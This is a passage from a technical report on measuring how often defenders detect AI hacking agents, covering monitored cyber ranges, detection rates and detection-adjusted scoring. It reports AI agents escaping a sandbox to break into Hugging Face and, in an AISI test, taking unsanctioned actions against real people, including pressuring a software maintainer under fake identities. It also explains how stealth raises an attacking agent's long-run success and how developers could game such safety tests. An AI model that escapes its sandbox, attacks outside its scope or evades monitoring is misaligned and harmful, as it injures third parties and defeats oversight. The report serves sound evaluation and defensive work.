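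A basic commercial alerting system flagged none of the autonomous agents' activity. A more advanced system with sensors on the machines, monitoring the same agents in the same network, flagged some of the aggressive behaviour, including unexpected network traffic and repeated attempts to take on other credentials. An evaluator who had only the basic system would have estimated D as zero.

The second system's result doesn't give a value for D either. The system raised alerts, but the trial didn't test whether an analyst who knew nothing about it would have recognised them as an attack. Traffic may also stand out more on a copy of a platform than among the activity of real users. The trial is better evidence that agents can be conspicuous than of how often defenders would catch them.

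Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, detected a real intrusion by AI agents in July 2026. OpenAI was running the agents internally when they escaped from their sandbox, an isolated test environment, and broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* attributes the intrusion mainly to an unreleased research model. The hacking took place between 9 and 13 July and involved more than 17,600 actions, according to Washington Examiner's *Hugging Face says OpenAI agent was in system days before attack*. Hugging Face wrote in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, that it had detected the intrusion earlier that week, largely with its own AI.

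Detection therefore came within about a week, sooner than in Mandiant's median case. But one detection in 17,600 actions is only 0.006% per action, while each of Picus's simulated attacks had a 14% chance of triggering an alert. Many of the agents' actions were probably small or repetitive steps, several of which would count as one attack in a simulation. An evaluator who uses a per-action rate has to define an action the same way the source of the rate does.

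### Low, middle and high assumptions

No single value of d fits this evidence, so an evaluator should calculate results for several. The data give the chance that defenders interrupt a run, and interruptions also prevent some successes. If an agent succeeds in a share p₀ of runs without defenders, and defenders are equally likely to interrupt runs that would have succeeded and runs that would have failed, then its success rate with defenders is p = p₀(1 − d).

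For an agent with p₀ = 0.30, the long-run chance of success, p/(p + d), is 0.91 if d is 0.03, 0.55 if d is 0.20, 0.23 if d is 0.50 and 0.07 if d is 0.80. The assumed value of d can therefore matter more than the difference between two generations of models.

The first two rows of the table use the constant-rate formula and probably understate the risk to an agent that works much faster than a person. The high values don't depend on the length of the run. For a network like the government body's in CISA's exercise, d is close to zero and ordinary pass@k is a reasonable score.

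| Assumption | d, run of 5 h 18 min | d, run of 15.4 h | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.01 | 0.03 | Median dwell time of 14 days across all cases, from Mandiant |
| Middle | 0.07 | 0.20 | Median of two days for continuously monitored clients, from Sophos |
| High, starting from a foothold | 0.50 | 0.50 | Mandiant's median, if one run contains two weeks of human work |
| High, starting from outside | 0.80 | 0.80 | Three break-ins stopped out of three at the water operator, from eWeek, with the small-sample correction |

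## Building a test network that detects and responds

To find out how often defenders would catch a particular agent, an evaluator has to test it on a network that can detect and respond to intrusions, because published figures can't provide that rate. To build the network, the evaluator installs sensors, generates ordinary background activity, fixes a false alarm rate, sets a delay for human review, defines the responses, and decides what the defender remembers between attempts.

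### Sensors

*A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity* (2026) describes a training environment for defensive AI that uses detection probabilities set in advance. That can be enough for training, but an evaluator who wants to measure D can't assume its value, so the test network needs working sensors on realistic machines. Ghanem explained that AISI chose virtual machines over containers because containers, which are lighter but share one operating system, make it hard to run Windows or monitor a network realistically.

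For *A Cyber Range Evaluation of Inductive Autonomous Network Incident Response Agents*, Nyberg, Sommestad and colleagues (2026) built a network of 37 virtual machines. Almost all of them sent their logs to Wazuh, a monitoring tool that checked the logs against its own rules and 586 more from a public collection. The monitoring servers were in a separate part of the network that neither attackers nor defenders could reach, so nobody could tamper with the logs. The automated attack tool also recorded its own actions, which an evaluator needs to know in order to tell a missed attack from no attack.

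Before testing any agents, the evaluator can run simulated attacks like Picus's and count how many raise an alert. If 80% do, compared with 14% for Picus's customers, the test network's sensors are far better than most companies', and D will be too high to apply to those companies.

### Background activity

Suppose a network produces a million events a day, 10 of them malicious, and its monitoring tool flags 90% of malicious events and 0.1% of harmless ones. The tool raises 9 true alerts and about 1,000 false ones, so fewer than 1 in 100 alerts are true. If analysts have time to read 100 alerts, chosen at random, they have a 61% chance of opening at least one true alert. If they recognise one in five of the true alerts they open, their chance of detecting the intrusion that day is about 17%.

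With no ordinary users, the same tool would raise only the 9 true alerts. The analysts would read all of them, and with the same one-in-five chance of recognising each, they would detect the intrusion 87% of the time. A test on an empty network would therefore overstate D by a factor of five.

Nyberg and colleagues tested their network with and without simulated users, who sent emails, opened files and used internal websites. With users present, the average chance of a false alert at each check rose from 1.7% to 3.3% for each kind of attack step. Defenders lost points both for machines the attacker controlled and for machines they took offline themselves. Against an attacker taking a direct route, a simple defense program that acted on every alert lost twice as many points when users were present. It also lost more to the attacker, perhaps because false alarms kept it busy.

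The kind of background activity matters as well as the amount. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) tested tools that look for AI agents under an outsider's control. When 2% of sessions were attacks, one detector raised 12.2 false alerts for every true one. If half of the sessions were attacks, four in five of its alerts would be correct. Changing only the share of harmless sessions that resembled attacks made the number of false alerts per true one vary from about 8 to 25. Background activity should therefore include harmless work that looks suspicious, such as an administrator running commands on other people's machines, which Nyberg and colleagues also simulated.

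### False alarms and review delays

To set the false alarm rate, the evaluator runs the network for several days with users but no attacker, so that every alert is false, then adjusts the tools until the number of alerts is realistic for the kind of organisation the test represents. All agents have to face the same setting, because it also affects how many attacks the tools catch. A low false alarm rate takes a long time to measure. At one alarm a day, ten days would give about ten alarms, with a typical error of three.

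The review delay depends partly on the false alarm rate. The million-event network raises about 42 alerts an hour. If each takes five minutes to read, reading them all would keep three and a half analysts busy around the clock. With three on duty, the queue would grow by six alerts an hour, and after a day a new alert would wait four hours. A simulated delay should therefore grow with the queue, and change with the time of day if the organisation has no night shift.

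The slowest response at the water operator in CISA's exercise took about 20 minutes. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy lasted 15.4 hours, so that delay would hardly matter unless the first alert came very near the end. But if the run began at 6 p.m. and analysts came in at 9 the next morning, they would have 24 minutes to find the right alert and act on it before the run ended at 9:24.

### Responses and what they disrupt

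Nyberg and colleagues' defenders could respond by shutting down a machine or cutting it off from other parts of the network. Both disrupt ordinary work. If the scoring doesn't penalize this disruption, a defender can win by switching everything off. *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues, 2026) set AI defenders against an AI attacker on a network of 30 machines. Without a defender, the attacker captured 20 of 30 flags. With defenders on every machine, or one defender in control of them all, it captured none. But the defenders had made every server unreachable, which would have stopped a real company's business. A test should therefore include simulated users who keep working during the attack, and the evaluator should report how many of their tasks fail.

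Some responses affect only one account. In *Optional Traps* (2026), the defender planted a decoy password where an attacking agent was likely to look, and revoked the access of whoever used it. This cut off the attacker in 19 of 20 sessions. The attacker stole nothing in any of them, but it also stole nothing in 20 sessions without the decoy, because in both cases the defender had removed a real leaked password. An evaluator needs a comparison network with the same security and no response to separate the effect of detection from that of better security. In another exercise, a legitimate AI agent triggered a decoy and lost its access, so the simulated users should include AI agents too.

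The evaluator also has to decide which responses end the campaign. In Nyberg and colleagues' network, the attacker started from a machine that the defenders could not see or act on, so the defenders could contain the attacker but never evict it. If only eviction ended the campaign, d would be zero however well they defended.

### What the defender remembers

Nyberg and colleagues restored the whole network from a saved copy before each run, then waited half an hour for it to settle. Each run was therefore a new campaign. To measure what happens within a campaign, the evaluator should preserve the network's state between attempts, including changed passwords, blocked addresses and the analysts' notes, and restore the saved copy only when the next campaign begins.

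The evaluator can reset the agent's memory separately from the network. If the network resets but the agent keeps its notes, the agent learns from each attempt and the defender doesn't. That may suit a test of an attacker who moves between identical targets, but it overstates the chance of success against one target whose defenders learn. The evaluator should also limit how long logs are kept, so that analysts can't look further back than analysts could in the organisation the test represents.

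### Recorded and live response

The simplest way to score a run is to let the agent finish, record all the alerts and decide afterwards when a defender would have stopped it. Suppose an agent triggers alerts after two and six hours and succeeds after seven. A defender who recognises the first alert and responds within half an hour stops the run, but one who misses it and takes two hours to act on the second is an hour too late. The evaluator can score both defenders from the same recording and add more with little extra work.

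This method is accurate if the first response would end the attempt, because nothing the defender did would have affected the agent before then. It works less well if the response removes only part of the agent's access. On a smaller network of six machines, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues put a defender on one of two web servers that had the same weakness. The attacker got in through the other server and captured four of six flags. A recording of an undefended run couldn't have shown how the agent would respond to losing the first server.

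Live response also shows whether an agent gives up, repeats the same action or becomes more conspicuous after losing access. But each run tests only one defender. An evaluator can record many runs, score them against several defenders, and repeat a smaller number with live response. If the live and recorded results differ a lot, the agent is probably adapting, and the recorded score is a poor guide to how it performs against a defender that responds.

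In *StealthBench*, Dawson and Wood (2026) ran eight models on 14 tasks, five times each, and had three AI judges read recordings of every run for mistakes that could expose an attacker. The judges agreed more about mishandled passwords than about how much activity was too much. Their verdicts can be used to compare how careful the agents were, but they don't give a value for D because the tests had no defender facing real alerts.

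### Rules, scripts, AI and people as defenders

An evaluator can choose among several kinds of defender. A defender with fixed rules counts certain alerts as detections. A scripted defender adds delays and follows a set procedure to choose responses. An AI defender investigates alerts and decides what to do, as a human team would.

| Defender | Cost | Repeatability | Realism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules | Almost nothing per run | Exact | Low, because nobody has to recognise the attack |
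| Scripted | Low once built | High | Moderate, if its delays and errors match real teams' |
| AI | From about a dollar per hour-long session | Varies between runs and model versions | Depends on the task |
| Human team | Wages for the whole run | Low, because people learn and get tired | High, if they have a normal workload |

The $1 figure comes from Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues, whose AI defenders cost between $1.31 and $63 per session. They report in their summary that defenders cut the attacker's success to 0–55%, but that range leaves out the weaker setups. When only one of the 30 machines had a defender, the attacker captured 18 to 21 flags, about as many as with no defender. In another scenario, a smaller model made by the researchers' own company detected the attacker ten times faster than Claude Opus 4.6, but it locked itself out of machines and failed to change stolen passwords.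 The attacker took over 11 of 13 machines, as many as with no defender.

Results on investigation tasks also vary widely. Kassianik and colleagues asked models 31 questions about recorded intrusions, and Claude Opus 4.8 earned 93.9% of the points at a cost of about $29. But the questions specified what to look for, and most included findings from earlier in the investigation. The data has been public since 2017, and models could answer a substantial share of the questions without seeing the logs, probably because the answers were in their training data.

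In *Cyber Defense Benchmark*, Chona, Kozlov and Kumar (2026) gave five models raw Windows logs and no such guidance. The best, Claude Opus 4.6, flagged only 3.8% of the malicious events. Jacobs's *AI Models Struggle to Defend Against Cyberattacks* describes results for 11 models on the benchmark. In those results, Claude Opus 4.6 found an average of 46% of the evidence for each stage of an attack, while several mid-priced models found about 2% and often stopped because they judged the task complete.

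The evaluator needs to know how often the defender recognises an intrusion at all and how often it reports one that isn't there. False reports matter because a defender that flags many harmless events might also find more malicious ones without being any more useful. Neither 3.8% nor 46% is a value for D, because an intrusion can leave thousands of malicious events and recognising one may be enough to expose it. These figures may also understate what a current AI defender can do, since Opus 4.6 is no longer among the strongest models.

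Tests of knowledge are a poor substitute for a test network. *Cybersecurity AI Benchmark (CAIBench)* (Sanz-Gómez, Mayoral-Vilches et al., 2025) found that models scored about 70% on security questions but only 20–40% in contests where they had to attack and defend at the same time. *OrgForge-IT* (2026) criticises a well-known suite for reducing security work largely to multiple-choice questions. Its own test has models search 51 days of raw records for signs of a disloyal employee.

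Nyberg and colleagues compared people with automated defenders on the same network. The following table gives average costs with simulated users present, where lower is better. One attacker took a direct route to its target, and the other explored more of the network.

| Defender | Direct attacker | Exploring attacker |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2,883 | 10,875 |
| Program that acts on every alert | 9,525 | 12,157 |
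| Best program trained by trial and reward | 5,812 | 8,597 |
| People | 2,956 | 2,875 |

People did best overall because they rarely acted on false alarms. Against the direct attacker, they lost more to the attack than the program that acted on every alert did, but they disrupted far less ordinary work. Doing nothing still led to a slightly smaller total loss because this attacker reached few valuable machines. Only five people took part, and they presumably expected an attack. Mixing in sessions without an attacker would make it harder for analysts to assume that every odd event is part of an attack.

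Human teams are hard to use for many runs. Twelve runs of 15.4 hours would take one analyst about 185 hours. Elastic, a software company, describes a military exercise with up to 40 defending teams in several countries, but an evaluator can't repeat that for every new model. A scripted defender is probably the best choice for routine tests, with occasional human sessions to check that its delays and recognition rates are realistic. AI defenders can be a useful addition if the evaluator keeps the model version fixed. Otherwise, an attacking agent's score could fall because the defender improved.

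### What to tell the agent

If nobody tells an agent that defenders are watching, the test shows how it behaves by default. Dawson and Wood gave their agents instructions that neither encouraged nor discouraged caution. To pass a run, an agent had to complete its task without a mistake that the judges considered serious enough to fail it. No model passed more than 54% of its runs. This is useful evidence about how an agent would perform for an unskilled criminal who gives it a target and leaves it to work.

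A skilled attacker would tell the agent that being caught ends the operation. An evaluator simulating that attacker should do the same, and let the agent stop whenever it judges the risk too high. The instructions should state the rule without explaining how to avoid detection, or the test would partly measure the evaluator's advice. Runs with and without this instruction need separate scores because it may change p as well as d.

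Suppose an uninstructed agent has p = 0.30 and d = 0.30, and the instruction makes it more cautious, lowering p to 0.20 and d to 0.05. It is then less likely to succeed in one attempt, but its long-run chance of success, p/(p + d), rises from 0.50 to 0.80. An evaluator who tested only the uninstructed agent would underestimate a patient attacker. The size of the effect is uncertain, and instructions don't always work. Dawson and Wood report that agents in real security tests made mistakes that exposed them, despite explicit instructions.

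### Who should see the detection results

A log that marks which of an agent's actions raised alerts could also serve as training data. A developer who rewarded an agent for avoiding those alerts would make the agent harder to detect, and this could happen by accident if test logs were included in a training set. Dawson and Wood published their tasks, run records and judges' verdicts to support both better monitoring and "the development of stealth-aware agents". The same details are useful for both purposes, so it matters who receives them.

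The agent should see only what a real intruder would, such as a password that no longer works. The people who maintain the range and those who build detection tools need the full logs. Ghanem pointed out that defenders can learn what agents' attacks look like from records of them. The model's developer usually needs only the totals for the whole test. If its safety staff have to examine individual runs, they should do so under an agreement that keeps the runs out of training.

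A developer who can submit hundreds of versions of a model can also use the totals to guide training by keeping the version with the lowest d. Evaluators should therefore limit the number of scored submissions and keep some detection rules secret. Secrecy makes the results harder for outsiders to check, so an independent reviewer should have access to the full logs. The public can see the totals, the false alarm rate and a general description of the defender.

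### Keeping agents inside the range

Agents can also act outside the test network. In the incident it reported in August 2026, AISI had run a hacking challenge 122 times across seven models, with open internet access and the developers' misuse filters switched off. In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions in total against real people and organisations. Nine of those runs were among the 43 with Anthropic's Mythos 5, and the tenth used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project and used fake identities to pressure a maintainer. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm.

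The activity began on 25 July, three days before the institute noticed it. Staff stopped every run within an hour of the alert, but the alert came from general security monitoring because nothing was monitoring the evaluation itself. A defended range therefore needs a second monitoring system at its boundary to stop anything that leaves the range. The simulated defender can't fill this role because it has to miss some attacks for the test to be realistic.

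Some of the causes could be worse in a defended range. Faulty instructions led some agents to believe they couldn't solve the challenge without going beyond its intended scope, though this doesn't explain all of the behaviour. AISI also thinks nearly impossible tasks push models towards breaking limits, and a defender that closes every planned route could have the same effect. The agents also weren't explicitly told to leave outside systems alone. Evaluators should state the limits, check that the task can be solved within them and let the agent give up.

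AISI paused its highest-risk cyber tests after the incident. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (AISI, 2026), published on 1 October, reports that AISI had resumed most testing after tightening controls on internet access, adding real-time monitoring and reviewing the design of its evaluations. Later that month, AISI (2026) wrote that test environments must prevent harm whether or not the models behave as expected. Newer models don't necessarily behave better. In September, AISI found that GPT-6 Astra attempted unsanctioned attacks on software suppliers in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models.

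Actions outside the range can spoil the results too. One agent left messages and reusable accounts on a public website, and later agents found and used them, so the runs were no longer independent. An evaluator should stop any run in which the agent leaves the range and exclude it when calculating p and d, along with later runs that could have used what the agent left behind. But if agents leave mostly when they are stuck, excluding those runs removes failures from the data. Excluding 10 failures from 122 runs would raise the measured success rate by 9%, so the evaluator should publish the number of excluded runs next to the score.

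## Turning test runs into a detection-adjusted score

Each run on a defended test network leaves a log with the times of the agent's actions, the alerts and the defender's responses. To turn these logs into a score, the evaluator decides how each run ended, counts the runs with each outcome and puts the counts into the stopping model. The arithmetic is short, and most of the possible mistakes are in the first step.

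### Classifying each run

In each run, the agent succeeds before it is detected, is detected first, or fails without being detected. The evaluator should define success in advance as an event that happens at a specific time, such as the agent gaining administrative control. A run counts as a success if that event happens before the defender cuts the agent off, even if an alert came first.

*A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents* (Bouke, 2026) proposes a standard log for tests of whether agents exceed their approved limits. In this scheme, a monitor that only observes doesn't change how a run ends, but one that stops the agent adds another possible ending. If detection comes after the agent has exceeded its limits, the log records the detection in a separate field and the run's classification stays the same.

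The same rule works for hacking tests. A success that the defender detects later is still a success, but the evaluator should record the late detection so they can rescore the run for other attackers. If the defender evicts the agent within a day in 3 of 12 successful runs, those 3 count as detections for an attacker who needs at least a day of access.

Late detection after a failed run needs a different rule. Suppose the agent gives up after six hours, and four hours later an analyst finds its traces and shuts off the attacker's access. If the attacker would have waited until the next day to try again, the failed run counts as a detection because it ended the campaign. The evaluator therefore has to keep the network and its defenders running after each failed run for as long as an attacker would wait before trying again.

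In some quiet failures the agent ran out of budget, and in others it gave up. The log should separate the two, because an agent that ran out of budget might have succeeded or been caught if it had had more time. Bouke audited 102 evaluations of agent safety and found that 79 did not distinguish running out of budget from failing.

Refusals also need a separate count. Kassianik and colleagues treated them as failures, which gave OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol a success rate of 9.4% on Cybench. The model refused 106 of 117 runs and solved the challenge in the other 11. *AgentCyberRange* excluded 12 refused runs by Claude Opus 4.7 from its success rates. Counting refusals as failures measures what the model can do for the public. Excluding them better estimates what an attacker could do with it after bypassing the safeguards, although the model may have refused harder tasks more often.

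### A worked example with 40 runs

Suppose an evaluator runs an agent 40 times against one network and counts 12 successes, 8 detections and 20 quiet failures. Then p is 12/40, or 0.30, and d is 8/40, or 0.20. The formulas from the stopping model give:

pass@5 = 1 − 0.70^5 = 0.83

detection-adjusted pass@5 = 0.30 × (1 − 0.50^5) / 0.50 = 0.58

With unlimited attempts the adjusted score rises only to 0.30/0.50, or 0.60, because just 3% of campaigns are still going after five attempts.

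Putting estimated rates into these formulas causes the same small-sample bias as it does for ordinary pass@k, and a similar correction removes it. With c successes, b detections and q quiet failures in n runs, the unbiased estimate is

c/(c + b) × [1 − C(q, k) / C(n, k)]

To see why, we can imagine shuffling the 40 logs and reading the first k. The term in square brackets is the probability that at least one of those runs ended the campaign, and c/(c + b) is the probability that the first run to end it was a success. The corrected estimate for five attempts is 0.59, and the corrected ordinary pass@5 is 0.85.

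The limit of 0.60 depends only on the 20 runs that ended the campaign, 12 of which were successes. Its 95% interval is about 0.39 to 0.78. (A method for making 95% intervals should produce a range that contains the true value in 95% of repeated tests.) The 20 quiet failures help estimate how quickly a campaign approaches the limit, but not the limit itself. Halving the width of the interval would take about 160 runs in total. At $168 a run, as on Zero Energy, these would cost about $27,000, excluding any human defenders.

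Small differences between agents are therefore hard to establish. A second agent with 16 successes and 4 detections would have a limit of 0.80, but its interval of 0.58 to 0.92 would overlap with the first agent's. The intervals also cover only chance variation on this one network. More runs on it can't show how an agent would do on a different network.

### How little a small sample establishes

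The interval above is a Wilson interval, which suits small samples. The more common method takes the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, and relies on averages of many results following a bell curve. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) shows that this method fails when there are few results. If defenders detect none of 10 runs, the standard error is zero, so the interval has no width and wrongly implies that d is known to be exactly 0. In simulations with 100 results each, the method's 95% intervals contained the true value only 92.5% of the time.

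Bowyer and colleagues recommend either the Wilson interval or a Bayesian interval that starts with all rates equally likely. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) found that both kinds work well for yes-or-no results and chose the Wilson interval.

When there are no detections, the evaluator can calculate an upper limit on the detection rate directly. If the true rate is d, the chance of no detections in n runs is (1 − d)^n. Setting this to 5% and solving for d gives the limit, 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

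| Runs without a detection | Highest detection rate still compatible |
|---|---|
| 3 | 63% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |

Ten runs can't distinguish an agent that almost always wins eventually from one that loses nearly half of its campaigns. An agent that succeeds in 3 of 10 runs and is never detected has an adjusted limit of 1, but if its true rates are p = 0.30 and d = 0.26, its true limit is 0.54.

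### Competing-risk curves

A single score also doesn't show when successes and detections happen. An evaluator can show this by plotting the share of runs that have succeeded by each point in time and the share that defenders have stopped. Medical statisticians call these cumulative incidence curves, and they call the two outcomes competing risks because whichever happens first prevents the other.

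Suppose the 40 runs could each last up to 15 hours, with the following results.

| Hours | Runs still going at the start | Successes | Detections | Succeeded so far | Detected so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–5 | 40 | 2 | 4 | 5% | 10% |
| 5–10 | 34 | 5 | 3 | 17.5% | 17.5% |
| 10–15 | 26 | 5 | 1 | 30% | 20% |

Half of the detections came in the first five hours, and most successes came later. A defender who became faster at catching early activity would therefore prevent more successes than one who improved only in the last five hours.

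*A note on competing risks in survival data analysis* (Satagopan, Ben-Porat and colleagues, 2004) explains how to calculate such curves in two steps. For each period, the evaluator finds the share of all runs still going at the start, then multiplies it by the proportion of those runs that succeeded during the period. In the second period this gives 0.85 × 5/34, or 12.5%, which is added to the 5% from the first.

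Simple counting gives the same answer here because every run could use the full 15 hours. The two-step method is needed when some runs stop early for unrelated reasons. Suppose a power cut had ended 4 of the 34 runs at the start of the second period, and 5 of the remaining 30 had succeeded. The curve would then rise by 0.85 × 5/30, or 14.2 percentage points. This assumes that the lost runs would have done as well as the others, which is reasonable for a power cut but not for a crash that the agent caused.

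Detection should be counted as an outcome of its own. Treating a detected run as unfinished would assume that an agent the defender has shut out still has the same chance of success as one that is still inside. In *Methodological biases in observational hospital studies of COVID-19 treatment effectiveness*, Martinuka, Hazard and colleagues (2024) measured the effect of this error with data on 478 hospital patients. The estimated probability of dying in the hospital was 55.3% when they counted patients who had left as unobserved, and 38.1% when they counted going home and moving to another facility as separate outcomes.

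An evaluator makes this error by applying ordinary pass@k to a monitored network. In the worked example, 30% of the campaigns still going at each attempt succeed on that attempt. If detected campaigns count as merely unfinished, the estimated share that succeed within five attempts (pass@5) is 1 − 0.70^5, or about 0.83, compared with 0.58 when detection counts as an ending. Within a single 15-hour run, the same error has a smaller effect, raising the estimated success rate from 30% to about 35%.

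The 0.83 figure is also wrong for a network without defenders, because the defenders interrupted some runs that would have succeeded. In medicine it is usually impossible to find out what would have happened without the competing event. *Competing risks data in clinical oncology* points out that the usual assumption, that the risks are independent, can't be tested. An evaluator who records alerts and lets every run finish doesn't need that assumption. If 3 of the 8 detected runs went on to succeed, the agent's success rate without defenders is 15/40, and its pass@5 is 0.90.

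*AgentCyberRange* already has half of what is needed for a detection-adjusted score. It plots success against the number of steps an agent may take, up to 150 for breaking into web applications and 500 for spreading through an internal network. Shaded bands show the range across three runs. Some of its networks include a simulated defender that reacts to suspicious activity, but the paper does not plot detection.

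To add a detection-adjusted score, the researchers would have to log the step at which the defender cut off the agent in each run. They would also need a single endpoint, such as control of a particular server, because their success rate counts many separate tasks, while detection can stop a campaign only once. Three runs per setting would be too few for a useful curve, since three runs without a detection are compatible with a detection rate of 63%.

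Plotting against steps makes it easier to compare agents that work at different speeds, and plotting against hours shows whether an agent finishes before a slow defender responds. One set of long runs is enough for either plot. Kassianik and colleagues found that DeepSeek V4 Flash solved 86.4% of challenges with a budget of $2.10 per run, and 76.1% when they cut the same runs off at $0.80. Their agents didn't know their budgets, but an agent that knows it has only five hours may take more risks than one that knows it has fifteen, and cutting the longer run short wouldn't show this.

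### Comparing scoring rules

Detection-adjusted pass@k is one of several ways to combine success and detection. The simplest alternative is to deduct points for every alert. *StealthCup* (Kern, Steffan and colleagues, 2025) used this rule in a competition where 52 people in 12 teams attacked a simulated company and its industrial equipment. The organisers deducted more points for severe alerts and adjusted the deductions for each monitoring tool, because some tools raise many minor alerts about harmless events. Teams could see their alerts almost immediately and reset their networks whenever they liked.

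The organisers wanted to test the monitoring tools, and the rule encouraged teams to try varied attacks. The rule is less suitable for estimating risk, because a team that set off an alert lost points but could carry on. A team also loses more points for ten alerts that nobody reads than for a single alert that leads to eviction.

Another option counts a run only if the agent succeeds without being detected, as Dawson and Wood do. A third option is the attacker's expected payoff, which subtracts a loss L for detection from a gain V for success. The first table below compares the first two rules with detection-adjusted pass@k for four invented agents. The deduction rule gives 100 points for a success and takes away 10 for each alert.

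| Agent | p | d | Alerts per run | Average points | Undetected success | Adjusted pass@5 | Adjusted limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worked example | 0.30 | 0.20 | 4 | −10 | 0.30 | 0.58 | 0.60 |
| Reckless | 0.30 | 0.70 | 12 | −90 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Barely active | 0.02 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0.02 | 0.10 | 1.00 |
| Idle | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | undefined |

The second table gives the average payoff of a campaign of up to five attempts, as a multiple of V, excluding the cost of computing.

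| Agent | L/V = 0.1 | L/V = 1 | L/V = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worked example | 0.54 | 0.19 | −0.58 |
| Reckless | 0.23 | −0.40 | −1.80 |
| Barely active | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Idle | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Under the deduction rule, an agent that does nothing beats one that succeeds in 30% of its runs. Limiting the total deduction creates the opposite problem, since an agent that has reached the limit can set off further alerts without losing more points. *OpenSec* (2026), a test of AI defenders, also limits the penalties for wrongly shutting things down, so a model that tries every available action can still score well.

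Counting only undetected successes gives the agent in the worked example and the reckless agent the same score, although the reckless agent's campaigns always end at the first attempt. A failed run scores zero whether or not the defender notices it, so an agent that expects to fail has no reason to avoid detection. A real attacker would want it to stay hidden so it could try again.

Detection-adjusted pass@k separates these two agents, but the barely active one has a perfect limit because defenders never catch it, even though it needs 50 attempts on average to succeed once. Evaluators should report the limit only next to a score for a realistic number of attempts. They should also fix the length of an attempt, because splitting each 15-hour run into three shorter attempts would change p, d and the meaning of k. Bouke found 17 different units of attempt in the audited evaluations, from single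 tool calls to minutes.

The payoff score handles inactivity correctly, because an attacker with a lot to lose would do better with the barely active agent. Its weakness is that the ranking depends on the chosen value of L/V. Evaluators can avoid relying on one choice by publishing scores for several values of L/V, along with the break-even value, p/d, above which attacking loses money. In the worked example, the break-even value is 1.5, with a 95% interval from about 0.6 to 3.6. Because that interval includes 1, the 40 runs don't establish whether an attacker with L equal to V should attack.

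Before testing real agents, the evaluator can check a scoring rule with an agent that does nothing. This kind of check exposed a fault in τ-bench, a test of customer service agents. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) found that a do-nothing agent passed 38% of the airline tasks and 6% of the retail tasks. In some tasks, the correct response was to refuse a customer's request and leave the database unchanged.

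A second check is to score an agent that sets off an alert at once, because a developer may want its model to look harmless in a safety test. Suppose changes in training make the model more conspicuous but no less skilled. If d rises from 0.20 to 0.50 and the success rate without defenders stays at 0.375, the adjusted pass@5 falls from 0.58 to 0.27, even though the model would be as dangerous as before on a network that nobody monitors.

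### False reassurance about poorly defended targets

That example is one case of a broader safety objection to adjusted scores, which is that a lower score may lead people to think a model is safer even though many of its potential targets have no effective defenders. AISI concluded from tests without defenders that Mythos Preview could at least attack small, weakly defended company networks once it had access to them. Adding a good defender to the test network would lower the score, but the conclusion about weakly defended companies would still be true.

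Evaluators can answer the objection by reporting unadjusted and adjusted figures together for several defender strengths. The table does this for the agent in the worked example, again on the assumption that defenders are equally likely to interrupt an attempt whether it would have succeeded or failed.

| Defender | d | p | Success within 5 attempts | Success with no limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
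| None | 0 | 0.375 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| Weak | 0.05 | 0.356 | 0.81 | 0.88 |
| Moderate | 0.20 | 0.300 | 0.58 | 0.60 |
| Strong | 0.50 | 0.188 | 0.27 | 0.27 |

An evaluator who scores recordings of complete runs against each defender doesn't need the assumption.

Averaging the rows would bring the problem back, because the average hides the risk to undefended networks. Suppose 900 of 1,000 networks have the strong defender and 100 have none. An attacker who makes up to five attempts on each network would break into about 90 of the 100 undefended ones, but the average chance of success across all 1,000 is only 0.33.

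Even a full table can mislead if a press release quotes only its lowest figure, so the evaluator should put the undefended result first. That result is also the better basis for deciding whether a model needs safeguards before release, because the developer can't control how well other people's networks are defended. The adjusted figures are more useful to an organisation that knows roughly how good its own monitoring is. The evaluator should also choose the defenders, the number of attempts and any threshold for concern before testing starts. Otherwise, a developer whose model scores 0.90 without defenders could add stronger defenders until the score falls below the threshold.

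## Which capabilities matter when attempts can be detected

Developers usually report the number of tasks a new model solves as evidence that it is better at hacking. On a monitored network, being quieter or knowing when to stop can matter as much as greater skill, and some abilities that look important in an undefended test matter less. The stopping model predicts how much each improvement is worth. Tests have measured skill and speed fairly well, but very few have measured d against a working defender, so most claims about quietness and judgement are still predictions.

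### Skill and quietness

If an attacker can keep trying until the campaign ends, the chance of success is p/(p + d), which equals 1/(1 + d/p). This depends only on the ratio p/d, so halving d has the same effect as doubling p. With a single attempt, the chance of success is just p. The next table covers numbers of attempts between these two extremes for an agent that starts with p = 0.10 and d = 0.10.

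| Attempts allowed | Original agent | p doubled | d halved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| 5 | 0.34 | 0.55 | 0.37 |
| 10 | 0.45 | 0.65 | 0.54 |
| 20 | 0.49 | 0.67 | 0.64 |
| No limit | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.67 |

With five attempts, doubling p adds about 22 percentage points, while halving d adds only 3 or 4. Being harder to detect helps mainly in long campaigns.

The table leaves out two other benefits of a lower d. Defenders interrupt some runs that would have succeeded, so an agent that is harder to detect has a somewhat higher p. A lower d also helps an attacker with something to lose, for whom even a single attempt is worthwhile only if V/L exceeds d/p.

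Skill also reaches a limit when an agent never fails without defenders. Every attempt on a monitored network then ends in success or detection, so p = 1 − d, and the agent can do better only by being caught less often. Halving d from 0.40 to 0.20 would raise its chance of success from 0.60 to 0.80. GPT-6.2 Astra may already be in this position on AISI's Zero Energy, where it succeeded in every run.

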